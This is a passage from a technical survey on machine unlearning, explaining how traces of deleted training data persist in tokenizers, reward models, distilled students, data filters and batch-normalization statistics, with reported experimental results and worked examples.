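The thread adds "jl" to the vocabulary, moves "can" from second place to third and pushes out "man". If the developer deletes "jl", the vocabulary still won't match a retrained one, because "man" is missing. Subtracting the thread's counts, as Cao and Yang did for their malware detector, works only up to the first merge that changes, because each merge alters the pairs available to the next one. The developer has to rerun the algorithm from that merge onward.

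### Recovering the mix of training data

Every merge was the most frequent pair at its step, so the merge list contains a lot of information about frequencies in the training text. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, used it to estimate how much of that text came from each language or type of source. They collect sample text for each category and apply the tokenizer's merges to it one at a time. Let cᵢ(p) be the frequency of pair p in the sample from category i at some step, and let αᵢ be that category's unknown share of the training text. If the tokenizer merged pair m at that step, then for every other pair p,

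Σ αᵢ cᵢ(m) ≥ Σ αᵢ cᵢ(p).

Here are some invented frequencies per million characters for two categories:

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| t + h | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| semicolon + line break | 0 | 20,000 |
| w + h | 12,000 | 1,000 |

Let α be the share of English. If the tokenizer merged "th" first, then 30,000α + 5,000(1 − α) ≥ 20,000(1 − α), so α is at least 1/3. If it then merged the semicolon pair before "wh", then 20,000(1 − α) ≥ 12,000α + 1,000(1 − α), so α is at most about 0.61. Later merges narrow the range.

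The samples never match the real training text exactly, so some of the inequalities conflict. Hayase and colleagues allow violations and look for the shares that minimize the total violation. This is a linear program, and solving it for a commercial tokenizer can take up to a day.

When the researchers tested the method on tokenizers they had trained themselves, the typical error was about 0.015 percentage points for mixtures of ten languages. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of five types of source, such as books and web pages, which share much of their vocabulary. The method also depends on good samples. When they used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on general web text, the error for ten languages rose to about 1.7 points.

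Hayase and colleagues estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on 99% English text, GPT-3.5's on 63% code and GPT-4o's on 39% text in languages other than English. Only the companies could check most of these figures. The estimate for the tokenizer of Meta's first LLaMA model was 23% books, although Meta had reported 4.5% for the model's training data. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mix.

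The estimates cover only broad categories, so nobody could use them to show that a corpus had contained a particular book.

### When a token points to one website

Checking which tokens exist is a more useful test for a single dataset. Jain and colleagues use a simple model in which a string becomes a token if its count in the training text reaches a cutoff. The cutoff is lower for a larger vocabulary because it has room for rarer strings.

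Suppose a string must appear at least 1,000 times in the corpus to become a token, and a website uses it 200 times. If the rest of the corpus uses it 900 times, the total is 1,100 with the website and 900 without it. The string becomes a token only if the developer used the website, so the token is evidence that they did. If the rest of the corpus uses the string 50,000 times, it becomes a token either way, so its presence in the vocabulary is not evidence that the developer used the website.

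An outsider doesn't know the background count but can train imitations of the target tokenizer, called shadow tokenizers, some with the website's text and some without. Suppose the string is a token in 80% of the shadow tokenizers trained with the website and in 10% of the others. Finding it in the real vocabulary then multiplies the odds that the developer used the website by 8. Two such tokens would multiply the odds by 64 if they were independent. Jain and colleagues show that, under their model, the most powerful test based on which tokens exist combines the evidence this way. Real tokens are not fully independent, because they compete for places in the vocabulary, as "jl" and "man" did.

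Under the model, merge order should also add almost nothing to a test for one website, because a few hundred pages barely change the ranking of common pairs, even though the ranking as a whole reveals the mix of languages. Tong and colleagues had tried a test based on merge order, which had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing.

### How well the tests work

Tong and colleagues ran their experiments on 4,133 websites from C4, a public collection of web text. They trained each target tokenizer on a random half of the websites and also trained 96 shadow tokenizers. To test whether a target had been trained on a given website, they divided the shadow tokenizers into those trained with the website and those trained without it, and set aside every token that appeared in both groups. They then checked which group shared more of its remaining tokens with the target.

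The test worked better against larger vocabularies, and larger websites were easier to detect. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the AUC was 0.747 for websites with fewer than 400 pages and 0.882 for those with 800 to 1,200. Training the 96 largest shadow tokenizers took a little over two hours, so this kind of test takes much less compute than one that needs thousands of reference language models.

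Jain and colleagues' method, RTAM-Fusion, measures how much of a website's text the target tokenizer encodes with rare tokens, which are tokens that few shadow tokenizers have. For example, rare tokens might make up 2% of the website's text under the target tokenizer, but only 0.5% on average under shadow tokenizers trained without the website. The excess suggests that the developer used the website. RTAM-Fusion combines several such measures and needs at most 20 shadow tokenizers.

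| Vocabulary | AUC, Tong and colleagues | AUC, RTAM-Fusion | Members found at 1% false positives, Tong and colleagues | Members found at 1% false positives, RTAM-Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| 140,000 | 0.736 | 0.816 | 29.7% | 27.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.771 | 0.875 | 34.6% | 36.8% |

RTAM-Fusion has a higher AUC than the older test at every vocabulary size, but at a low false-positive rate it finds fewer members unless the vocabulary is large. Jain and colleagues explain that the most confident detections come from tokens that are almost unique to one website, and a small vocabulary has few of them.

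These results are about whole websites. A single record rarely repeats a string often enough to create a token. But when Tong and colleagues inserted an invented string 40 times into a single document, their tests detected such documents perfectly.

Forty uses were enough because the training text was only about 840,000 pages. With a thousand times as much similar text and the same vocabulary size, the cutoff would be about a thousand times as high, so the document would have to repeat the string tens of thousands of times. The token "davidjl" may be a real case. Software developer Simon Willison noted in 2023 that it might refer to a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum about counting.

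By the same reasoning, an ordinary website should be harder to detect in a commercial tokenizer trained on much more text. Tong and colleagues couldn't check this, because companies don't publish which websites they used. Their tests still worked, with an AUC of 0.757, when the shadow tokenizers were trained on a different collection of text than the target.

### Deleting the telltale tokens

A developer might respond to a deletion request by removing only the tokens that point to the forget set from the tokenizer. Jain and colleagues tried this on a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. The AUC of their usual test fell from 0.822 to 0.548, so the removal seemed to have worked.

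Adapting the test to the removal by changing the weight it gave to different levels of rarity raised the AUC to 0.653. A different test, which measured how compactly the tokenizer encoded each website's text, reached 0.694.

The second test works because removing a token changes how the tokenizer splits text that contained it. Suppose that without "davidjl", the tokenizer splits the name into "dav", "id" and "jl". A website that uses the name 5,000 times then takes 10,000 more tokens to encode, while most other websites are unaffected.

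Some of this splitting is correct, since a tokenizer retrained without the website would also lack some of its tokens. But removing too many tokens would create a new trace. If the rest of the corpus uses a string 1,100 times and the cutoff is 1,000, a retrained tokenizer would keep that string as a token. Deleting the token because the website also used it would split the website's text more finely than retraining would. Jain and colleagues have no theorem for how large such an effect should be.

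This experiment provides more direct evidence than the others, but the researchers removed tokens rather than retraining on a smaller corpus. They also don't report how many websites the adapted tests could identify with few false positives.

### Other ways to reduce the trace

Another option is to remove every rare token, whichever website it came from. Tong and colleagues deleted tokens that occurred fewer than 64 times in the training text. With a vocabulary of 200,000, this lowered their test's AUC from 0.771 to 0.717. Each remaining token covered 0.5% to 1.1% less text on average, which makes the model slightly slower and more expensive to run.

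Tong and colleagues also tried choosing merges at random, giving a pair that occurs n times a probability proportional to e^(λn). If λ is 0.01, a pair that occurs 1,000 times is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that occurs 900 times. This resembles a standard method for differential privacy, but they don't claim that guarantee, because one website can contribute many copies of a pair. Random selection gave much better protection only when it also made the tokenizer much less efficient.

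Jain and colleagues tested these defenses with adapted attacks and added one of their own, which limits how much each website can contribute to the counts. The results below are for vocabularies that had 200,000 tokens before any removal:

| Defense | AUC of the best adapted test |
|---|---|
| Delete telltale tokens | 0.694 |
| Delete tokens with fewer than 64 uses | 0.761 |
| Delete tokens with fewer than 256 uses | about 0.591 |
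| Randomize the merges | 0.710 to 0.712 |
| Limit each website's contribution | 0.725 |

The lowest AUC required deleting about 115,000 of the 200,000 tokens. Limiting each website's contribution had looked much better on a vocabulary of 12,000 tokens, where the AUC was 0.523. A larger vocabulary includes rarer strings, and even a small contribution can decide whether a rare string becomes a token.

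With a vocabulary of 80,000 tokens, deleting those with fewer than 32 uses raised RTAM-Fusion's AUC from 0.750 to 0.823, even though the deletion was meant as a defense. This is probably because Jain and colleagues retuned the test for the defended tokenizers but used one fixed formula for all the undefended ones. If so, a better-tuned test might also do better on tokenizers with no defense.

A developer could also prevent many of these tokens from forming. *From Where Words Come* (Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov, 2026) found that tokenizers for computer code contained strings from individual software projects, such as "PHPFHIR" from a project named FHIR. Its modified algorithm skips any merge whose pair occurs in too few projects. A token can't occur in more projects than the pieces it contains, so skipping one merge also rules out every longer token that would have been built from it.

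Requiring at least 20 projects didn't make the tokenizer less efficient. For Java code, it raised the average text per token from 3.90 to 3.92 bytes, because the freed places in the vocabulary went to strings that were useful in other projects.

Chizhov and colleagues designed the rule to avoid wasted tokens and didn't run membership tests. The rule would block a username that appears on only one website, but it would allow the string with 900 background uses and 200 from one website if enough other websites also used it. That token would still depend on the deleted website.

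### Discarding the merge list

Sawada and Goyal (*Train It and Forget It*, 2025) propose keeping a tokenizer's vocabulary but discarding its merge list after training. The tokenizer then needs another rule for splitting text. One rule repeatedly takes the longest token that matches the start of the remaining text. Another finds the split with the fewest tokens. In their example, the original merges split "quantize" into "qu", "an" and "tize". The longest-match rule gives "quanti", "z" and "e", and the fewest-tokens rule gives "quant" and "ize".

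Both rules and a shuffled merge list were tested on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, which had been trained with the usual merges and was not retrained. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches that of a human translation. MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1, measures how much generated text resembles human writing.

| Splitting rule | MMLU | Czech to English (BLEU) | Open-ended text (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|---|
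| Original merge list | 0.656 | 18.4 | 0.904 |
| Longest match | 0.705 | 12.8 | 0.985 |
| Fewest tokens | 0.678 | 13.0 | 0.927 |
| Shuffled merge list | 0.617 | 3.5 | 0.245 |

The BLEU score for Czech fell by about 30% under both rules, although Sawada and Goyal describe the losses in translation as small. On the other two tests, the new rules did at least as well as the original merges.

Discarding the merge list also doesn't hide the merge order by itself, because tokenizers often number their tokens in order of creation. Hayase and colleagues point out that anyone can rebuild the list from those numbers. The developer would have to shuffle the numbers as well, which is harmless if the model's stored values for each token move with them. Even then, the vocabulary would contain the same tokens, so a test for one website would work as well as before. The proposal mainly protects against estimates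 of the data mix, which Sawada and Goyal acknowledge outside auditors may want to make.

### Replacing the tokenizer

The exact remedy is to train a new tokenizer on the retain set. Training is quick (Hayase and colleagues needed about ten minutes for 10 gigabytes of text), but the old model can't simply use the new tokenizer.

A language model has an embedding table, which stores one learned vector for each token number. In GPT-4's tokenizer, number 23282 is the username "davidjl" with a space in front. If a new tokenizer gives that number to "river", the model looks up the username's vector whenever it reads "river". The developer can avoid this by copying each vector to its token's new number, but a token that wasn't in the old vocabulary has no vector to copy. In the example at the start of this section, retraining the tokenizer adds "man", which the model has only seen as "m" and "an".

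The rest of the network has also adapted to the old way of splitting text. Shuffling the merge list, for example, made the model's open-ended writing much worse, even though the model kept all its tokens and vectors. Smaller changes may do little harm. When Sawada and Goyal deleted merges at random, scores on question answering and translation started to fall only after they had removed about 70,000 of the roughly 150,000 merges.

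More training can help a model adapt to a new tokenizer. In *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022) studied a related problem, how to build a tokenizer for text on people's phones that they weren't allowed to collect. A tokenizer built from unsuitable public text raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, by 20%. They trained a model with differential privacy, generated text from it and built a new tokenizer from that text. After updating the embeddings and training further, they came within 1% of the performance they would have had with a tokenizer built from the private text.

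The new tokenizer depends on people's data only through the private model, so the model's privacy guarantee also covers the tokenizer. A developer could use the same approach after a deletion, but would first have to remove the deleted data's influence from the model. If the model still often produced the deleted username, the new tokenizer could learn it again.

Developers often reuse existing tokenizers when they train new models from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes filtering the models' training data for harmful content, but their tokenizer extends the one from GPT-4o, so the filtering couldn't remove inherited tokens. Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, but *VaultGemma* (2025) states that the model uses the same non-private tokenizer as earlier Gemma models, so its privacy guarantee doesn't cover the vocabulary. Meta copied the first 100,000 merges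 in Llama 3's tokenizer from GPT-3.5's, according to Hayase and colleagues. If those merges contain a trace of someone's data, Meta can't remove it by deleting records from its own corpus.

Keeping the old tokenizer can also leave a new trace of removed data. Suppose a developer deletes all of a user's posts and retrains the network from scratch, but the username remains in the vocabulary. The token never appears in the new training data, so the network never learns a useful vector for it. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) presents ways to find such under-trained tokens automatically. These tokens can cause strange behaviour. Willison reported that when people asked GPT-4 to repeat "davidjl", it answered with strings such as "jndl".

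An under-trained username would suggest that the name was common in the tokenizer's training text but rare or absent in the model's. The developer may have deleted the user's posts, or the two datasets may have been different from the start. Many under-trained tokens are unrelated to anyone's data. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* identifies about 936 tokens with unusually short vectors in gpt-oss and describes them as reserved tokens and single bytes.

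Before replacing a tokenizer, a developer should check whether the forget set was ever in its training text. Chizhov and colleagues trained their main tokenizers on a random 0.25% of the documents they had collected, so any one document had a 1 in 400 chance of being included. If the developer kept a list of the sampled documents and none of the forget set is on it, the tokenizer has no trace to remove.

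## Reward models

Like a tokenizer, a reward model affects another model. One person's rating can influence both the reward model and the chat model trained with its scores, and removing that influence from one doesn't remove it from the other.

### How a rating reaches the chat model

Ratings usually come as preference pairs. A person reads two responses to a prompt x and chooses the better one. Call the chosen response y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. The reward model gives each response a score, r. Most developers train it with the Bradley-Terry model, which converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would choose the first:

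p = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)).

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference d is 1.5, and the model gives the choice a probability p = σ(d) of 0.82. Training raises the total log p across all the pairs. The slope of log σ(d) is 1 − p, so choices with a lower probability have more effect. A choice with a probability of 0.2 pushes the scores apart 16 times as hard as one with a probability of 0.95.

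The developer then trains the chat model by reinforcement learning. The chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty of strength β discourages the chat model from moving far from its starting point. In the ideal solution, which Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, restate,

new probability of y ∝ starting probability of y × e^(r(x, y)/β).

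Suppose β is 0.5, and the starting model is equally likely to give a short or a long answer to some question. If the reward model scores the short answer 0.2 higher, the trained chat model will give it 60% of the time. If Alice's ratings have widened that gap to 1, it will give the short answer 88% of the time, though one person would rarely have such a large effect. This can happen even if the chat model is never trained on any text that Alice read or wrote.

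Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the reward through the chat model's own probabilities, then substitutes that into the Bradley-Terry formula:

p = σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)]).

Here π is the chat model and π₀ is its starting version. The developer has only one model to clean, but it trained directly on the rated responses.

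### Counterfactual memorization

A reward model that predicts Alice's choice correctly hasn't necessarily memorized it. Most people might have chosen the same response. Counterfactual memorization separates the two cases by comparing models trained with and without the pair:

memorization = average p when the pair was in training − average p when it was not.

If the averages are 0.90 and 0.60, the score is 0.30. The second average estimates what a retrained reference would do, so after a deletion the reward model should give Alice's choice a probability of about 0.60. A probability of 0.90 would suggest that the trace is still there, and a probability of 0.10 would mean that the developer had taught the model the opposite preference.

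In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured memorization on two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs from 1,400 people, who rated responses from 21 language models. The English part of the Community dataset has about 137,000 pairs from 770 people, and all its responses came from one model. For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models with 1 billion parameters each, one per subset of the data. Each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from the other five.

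All of a person's pairs were held out together, which suits a deletion request from one person but can't isolate the effect of a single rating. The individual scores are also noisy, because there are only five held-out models per pair.

Strongly memorized pairs were rare. For most pairs, the reward model gave the person's choice a high probability whether or not it had trained on the pair, so correctly deleting one of these pairs should change almost nothing.

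The memorized pairs had several things in common:

- **Strong preferences.** When people strongly preferred one response, the reward model predicted their choice much better if it had trained on the pair. On held-out pairs, the strength of the preference made little difference. Verhoeven and colleagues call these pairs easy, but they were easy only for the people rating them. For PRISM, the training loss also used the strength of each preference, which may explain part of the effect. The loss for Community had no such information, and the pattern appeared there too.
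- **The model that wrote the response.** In PRISM, the reward model learned to favour the style of certain language models and memorized cases where people chose a response from a less popular one.
- **How the raters were recruited.** In Community, memorization was high for people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment round, which aimed to include more people with less education. The reward model never received this information, so it must have picked up the pattern from their prompts and choices.
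- **Exceptions to simple rules.** The reward model expected people to prefer long, compliant answers. It had to memorize cases where they chose a short answer or a refusal.

The last result matters for deletion because the people whose ratings leave the largest traces often disagree with the majority. The average trace across all deleted pairs could be small even if a few unusual raters remain easy to detect.

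These experiments give only indirect evidence about deletion, and the amount of memorization depends on the training. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes over the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was highest after one, so they probably saw more memorization than a developer who stopped earlier would. But they trained only about 2% as many parameters as the full model has, which usually reduces memorization. A model with 3 billion parameters memorized slightly more and showed the same patterns.

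### How much the chat model picks up

The reward model passes very little of its training text on to the final model. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested this with synthetic Python programs. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the two-model process described above.) They counted a program as memorized if the final model almost exactly reproduced a missing part of it and a model that had never seen the program didn't.

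A model fine-tuned directly on a set of programs memorized 17.6% of them. When the programs were used to train the reward model instead, the final model after RLHF memorized 0.9%. Two other models trained with IPO, a relative of DPO, memorized 18.2% and 19.5%. The gap between IPO and RLHF may partly reflect the different models. It was also much smaller on a second set of programs, which contained invented personal file paths, where the rate was 0.6% with IPO and zero with RLHF.

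But a chat model can learn from the ratings without copying any text. In one of Pappu and colleagues' runs, the penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak, and the final model answered every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python. They suspect this happened because 40–50% of the lines in the programs were comments, and the reward model had learned to score comments highly. A search for copied programs would have missed this influence.

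Membership tests show a similar difference between the two kinds of training. An early test, by Feng and colleagues, measures how much training changed the probability of each response in a pair:

score = π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻).

If training doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the score is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A high score suggests the pair was in the training data. The table shows the test's AUC for chat models trained with DPO and PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a reward model.

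| Chat model | Stack Exchange answers: DPO | Stack Exchange answers: PPO | Film reviews: DPO | Film reviews: PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.899 | 0.515 | 0.771 | 0.549 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.928 | 0.519 | 0.692 | 0.519 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.932 | 0.522 | 0.556 | 0.513 |

The film reviews were an easier task because the preferred review was simply the more positive one. Mistral-7B learned this rule almost immediately and applied it equally well to new pairs, so the test had little to detect.

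The ratings may have left a trace despite the PPO results. The test is much better suited to DPO, which directly raises a quantity very similar to the test's score, than to PPO, which trains on responses that the chat model writes itself. Feng and colleagues also tested only the chat models, so the reward model behind the PPO results may have memorized many of the pairs.

Newer work confirms that DPO can leave a strong trace. In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) adapted the test to Gemma 2 2B and reached an average AUC of 0.804 over three runs. Each run had only 100 training steps and tested at most 100 member pairs, so the model had apparently seen most of those pairs just once. Hayes and colleagues' attack used much more compute but did worse on ordinary training text that a model had seen once. However, the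 small test sets make the 0.804 figure uncertain.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that fine-tuning with differential privacy didn't protect preference pairs well enough. Training on synthetic pairs generated with differential privacy reduced the accuracy of the paper's membership test to nearly that of guessing.

An attacker may already know that Alice rated a pair of responses and want to know which one she chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) tests for this kind of leak by comparing guesses based on the trained model with guesses based on a model that never saw the choices. If the guesses are right 80% of the time with the trained model and 65% with the other, only the 15-point difference is evidence of a trace, because people's choices are often predictable even without seeing them.

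Some reinforcement learning uses no human ratings and rewards the model only for reaching a correct final answer. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that such training widened the gap in loss between training problems and new ones by less than 0.01, compared with 0.16 after supervised training on worked solutions. That is a weak trace by the usual measure, but loss may be the wrong measure. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) instead looks for changes in the model's rewards and behaviour, and a similar test might find more in chat models trained with PPO.

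### Removing a rating from both models

The developer can easily erase Alice's prompts, the responses she compared and her choices from the preference database. Her prompts may also be in the separate collection used for reinforcement learning, so the developer has to check that too. Deleting these records doesn't change the weights of the reward model or the model trained with it, so both still reflect her ratings.

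Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, describe a way to update both models. Their aim is to fix bad answers, so they begin by finding the preference pairs that seem responsible for them. They then work through the two models in order:

1. They reverse the reward model's training on those pairs, using gradient steps that lower log p instead of raising it.
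2. They fine-tune the chat model to score well under the new reward model on the prompts that had received bad answers. A penalty discourages changes to its answers on the other prompts.

In one experiment, researchers unlearned 1,073 of 44,800 pairs. A separate reward model scored the chat model's answers higher than those of its starting version 68.3% of the time before unlearning and 76.4% of the time afterwards.

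A developer could use the same two steps for a deletion request, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the pairs' influence was gone. They didn't compare the result with a retrained system or run a membership test. Someone who requests deletion wants a pair's influence removed completely, but Liu and colleagues list this as a disadvantage of retraining, because a pair that causes one bad answer may improve others.

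The reversed training can also go too far. Each reversed step moves the two scores closer together by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so the steps grow as p falls and are four times as large at p = 0.6 as at p = 0.9. If 0.6 is the correct value, the steps are still growing when p passes it, and the reward model will eventually score the response Alice rejected above the one she chose. The developer needs a stopping point, which they could estimate by training a few reward models without her data.

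Unlearning methods can also be applied directly to the chat model. Liu and colleagues say the pair can't be unlearned this way because it is a comparison, while the chat model produces single responses. But DPO shows that a chat model can learn from comparisons, and *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) applies standard unlearning methods to preference data in this way, compares the results with retraining, and runs a membership test. If the chat model was trained by reinforcement learning, however, reversing a DPO step wouldn't undo what that training did, and the reward model would stay the same.

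### What remains after cleaning only one model

Alice's ratings had widened the reward gap between a short and a long answer from 0.2 to 1. The table shows how often the chat model would give the short answer after each kind of cleaning. The last column assumes the developer later reruns reinforcement learning from the original starting model, using whatever reward model is in storage.

| What the developer cleans | Short answers now | Short answers after repeating the training |
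|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 88% | 88% |
| Reward model only | 88% | 60% |
| Chat model only | 60% | 88% |
| Both models | 60% | 60% |

If the developer cleans only the reward model, people continue to use a chat model shaped by Alice's ratings. If only the chat model is cleaned, her influence returns with the next round of training, or possibly sooner if the reward model is also in live use. Some systems generate several answers and show the one with the highest reward, and *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) points out that every answer chosen this way leaks some information about the reward model's training data.

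After cleaning the reward model, the developer also has to restart training from the version of the chat model that existed before reinforcement learning, if they still have it. Suppose they instead continue training the old chat model, with a penalty for moving away from its current behaviour. The old model gives the short answer with odds of about 7.4 to 1. Training to the optimum would multiply those odds by e^(0.2/0.5), or about 1.5, which gives 11 to 1. The chat model would then give the short answer 92% of the time, further from the correct 60% than before.

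All these percentages come from the formula for the ideal solution, which real training usually doesn't reach. There seems to be no published experiment that deletes ratings from one of the two models and measures what remains in the other. The closest evidence comes from *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), which found that once reinforcement learning had reinforced a false statement, the chat model generally retained it equally well at later checkpoints. The later training used the same rewards, so this result doesn't show what training against a cleaned reward model would do, but it gives no reason to expect the influence of deleted ratings to fade by itself.

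### Students and filtered data

Other models can also pass on deleted data. In distillation, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student may never be trained on the teacher's data, but the deleted record influenced the outputs it was trained to imitate. *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* (2025) explains that removing a record from the teacher normally means retraining the whole student.

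Splitting the teacher into shards, as SISA does, isn't enough to prevent this. If four teachers jointly label every example, retraining one can change every label. The paper's method, PURGE, also splits the student's training data, so each teacher influences only part of it. When someone deletes a record from one teacher's shard, the developer retrains that teacher and only the affected part of the student.

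A data filter can pass on the influence of data that the model never trains on. A hospital might use its private images to pick similar images from a public collection, then train a model on the public images alone. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies a filter that scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private one. Suppose a public image has a similarity of 0.9 to Alice's scan and 0.6 to Bob's, and the filter keeps everything above 0.8. The image gets into the training set only because of Alice's scan. If the hospital deletes her scan, it may lawfully keep the public image, but the image's place in the training set is a trace of her data. To remove that trace, the hospital has to run the filter again and retrain the model on the new selection.

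Many deletions would need no retraining. In a collection of medical images, 98% of the private images weren't the closest match for any public image, so removing one of them would change nothing. The other 2% were much more exposed. To test whether the final model could reveal private images, Wahdany and colleagues planted images with misleading captions in the public collection, each designed to pass the filter only if a particular private image was present. With 100 private satellite images, this method identified up to 21.4% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. For each test, they checked which planted images the filter had selected, without training a new model. They had confirmed separately that a model learns a detectable signal from the planted images.

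Deleting the most exposed images leaves others exposed in their place. Once Alice's scan is gone, the public image's score drops to 0.6 and depends on Bob's scan instead. Wahdany and colleagues found that removing the most vulnerable private images didn't stop the leak. Adding noise to the similarities worked better. With a differential privacy parameter of ε = 10, the share of private images that an attacker could identify from the filter's scores fell from 98.4% to 1.1%, about the same as guessing.

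## Normalization statistics, adapters and saved checkpoints

A model file often contains numbers that gradient training never adjusted. In many image models, these include running averages of the network's activations, which the training software calculates from the training data. An unlearning method that changes only the weights can leave these averages unchanged, including any contribution from deleted data. An audit of 263 published models found that deleted data had almost no effect through these averages.

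### Running averages in batch normalization

A batch normalization layer rescales each channel, which is one of the features that the network computes. If x is the channel's value, the layer outputs

y = γ(x − μ) ÷ √(σ² + ε) + β.

Gradient descent adjusts γ and β, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The other two numbers, μ and σ², are the channel's mean and variance. During training, the layer normalizes with the current batch's mean and variance, and also updates running versions to use after training. As *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) explains, the update for the mean is

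μ ← (1 − m)μ + mμ_B,

where μ_B is the batch's mean and m is 0.1 by default. The variance has the same kind of update.

Suppose a channel averages 1 on the retained images and 6 on a class to be deleted, which makes up 10% of the data. The running mean settles near 1.5. If the developer freezes the statistics and runs gradient ascent on the deleted class, the weights change but the stored mean stays at 1.5. If the statistics aren't frozen, each batch from the deleted class moves the mean towards 6. It reaches 1.95 after one batch and 5.45 after 20, assuming the channel still responds to the images in the same way. The stored mean would then depend more on the deleted class than it did before unlearning.

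Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *PURGE*, which is unrelated to the distillation method of the same name. In early runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, test accuracy collapsed to 21.6% within a few hundred steps because batches from a single class had overwritten the normalization statistics. Freezing the statistics fixed the problem.

A single record leaves a much smaller trace than a class does. With m = 0.1, a batch from 50 steps before the end of training has a weight of 0.05% in the final mean, and one record is a small part of that batch.

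### An audit of 263 published models

Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, tested image classifiers from two public collections, MU-Bench and Unlearning Comparator. They included only the 263 checkpoints whose published scores they could reproduce. Their test has three steps:

1. Keep every trained weight exactly as it is.
2. Recalculate the running means and variances from retained images.
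3. Measure accuracy again on the forget set, the retain set and the test set.

For the 221 checkpoints from MU-Bench, they repeated the test ten times with different samples of 8,000 retained images. They counted a score as moved only if it rose by more than 1.2 percentage points all ten times. They chose 1.2 points because it was the typical spread between MU-Bench's own runs with different random seeds.

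Forget-set accuracy changed for 47 checkpoints, retain-set accuracy for 39 and test-set accuracy for 40. The typical rise among the 47 was 2.2 points. The effect also varied within methods. One method's average shift was small enough to ignore, but 8 of its 45 checkpoints still changed.

For the most affected method, accuracy rose by an average of 2.5 points on the forget set, 2.2 on the retain set and 1.9 on test images that the model had never seen. The old statistics had been making the whole model worse, so the rise in forget-set accuracy does not show that deleted knowledge came back.

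In Unlearning Comparator, where each checkpoint has had an entire class deleted, recalculating the normalization statistics did not change forget-set accuracy. For one checkpoint with the "airplane" class deleted, recalculation raised accuracy on the retained classes from 90.0% to 99.5%, while accuracy on airplanes stayed at zero.

The choice of statistics can also determine whether a method passes its benchmark. A model passes MU-Bench if its forget-set and test accuracies differ by at most 5 points. Changing the statistics widened one model's gap from 4.1 to 5.7 points, so it would fail. Shen and Li found 12 such reversals across the two collections, but only two were both larger than ordinary recalibration could explain and consistent across all ten repeats.

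### Why the deleted data is not the cause

To find out why the statistics matter, Shen and Li recalculated them for the ten MU-Bench checkpoints that had moved most and the ten that had moved least, using different sets of 8,000 images. One set contained only retained images. Another included deleted images in proportion to their share of the original training data. A third included as many deleted images as were available.

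Adding deleted images barely changed the scores, although it should have changed them if the statistics carried the deleted data's influence. Forget-set accuracy rose by an average of 0.015 points with the proportional share and 0.057 points with the maximum. The largest average change for any checkpoint was 0.27 points.

Stale normalization statistics would explain this. Suppose unlearning halves the weights that feed a channel, so its true mean falls from 1 to 0.5. If the stored mean is still 1, the layer subtracts too much from every input, even if the developer calculated that mean from retained images alone.

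CF-k, a method that retrains only a model's last few layers, keeps the original normalization statistics, which include data from the deleted class. Recalculating them changed accuracy on the retained classes by only 0.05 points. Statistics that include deleted data can therefore be harmless when most of the weights still match them.

Shen and Li also trained their own classifiers on photographs of house numbers. They fine-tuned copies on retained images only, once with the normalization statistics updating and once with them frozen. The resulting weights were identical, but test accuracy was 95.7% with updated statistics and 86.2% with frozen ones. The frozen statistics had worked well with the original weights, so the drop in accuracy came from the mismatch between the old statistics and the new weights.

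This is direct evidence that a component fitted to deleted data doesn't necessarily preserve a useful amount of it. The evidence is strongest for accuracy. A membership measure on MU-Bench also didn't change after the recalculation, but the swap experiment used checkpoints with a percentage of their training images removed, not a whole class with unusual averages. An old mean that includes deleted data also still doesn't meet a definition that covers everything the company stores. Shen and Li write that their result "licenses … reproducibility, not deletion safety".

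Stale statistics can also hide knowledge that is still in the weights. Shen and Li describe a concurrent paper by Kalani and colleagues, *The BatchNorm Illusion* (2026), in which recalculating the statistics raised forget-set accuracy by up to 78 points. If the new statistics come only from retained images, the recovered answers must have been in the weights. Shen and Li saw recoveries of about that size only in models that had already failed their benchmark's test.

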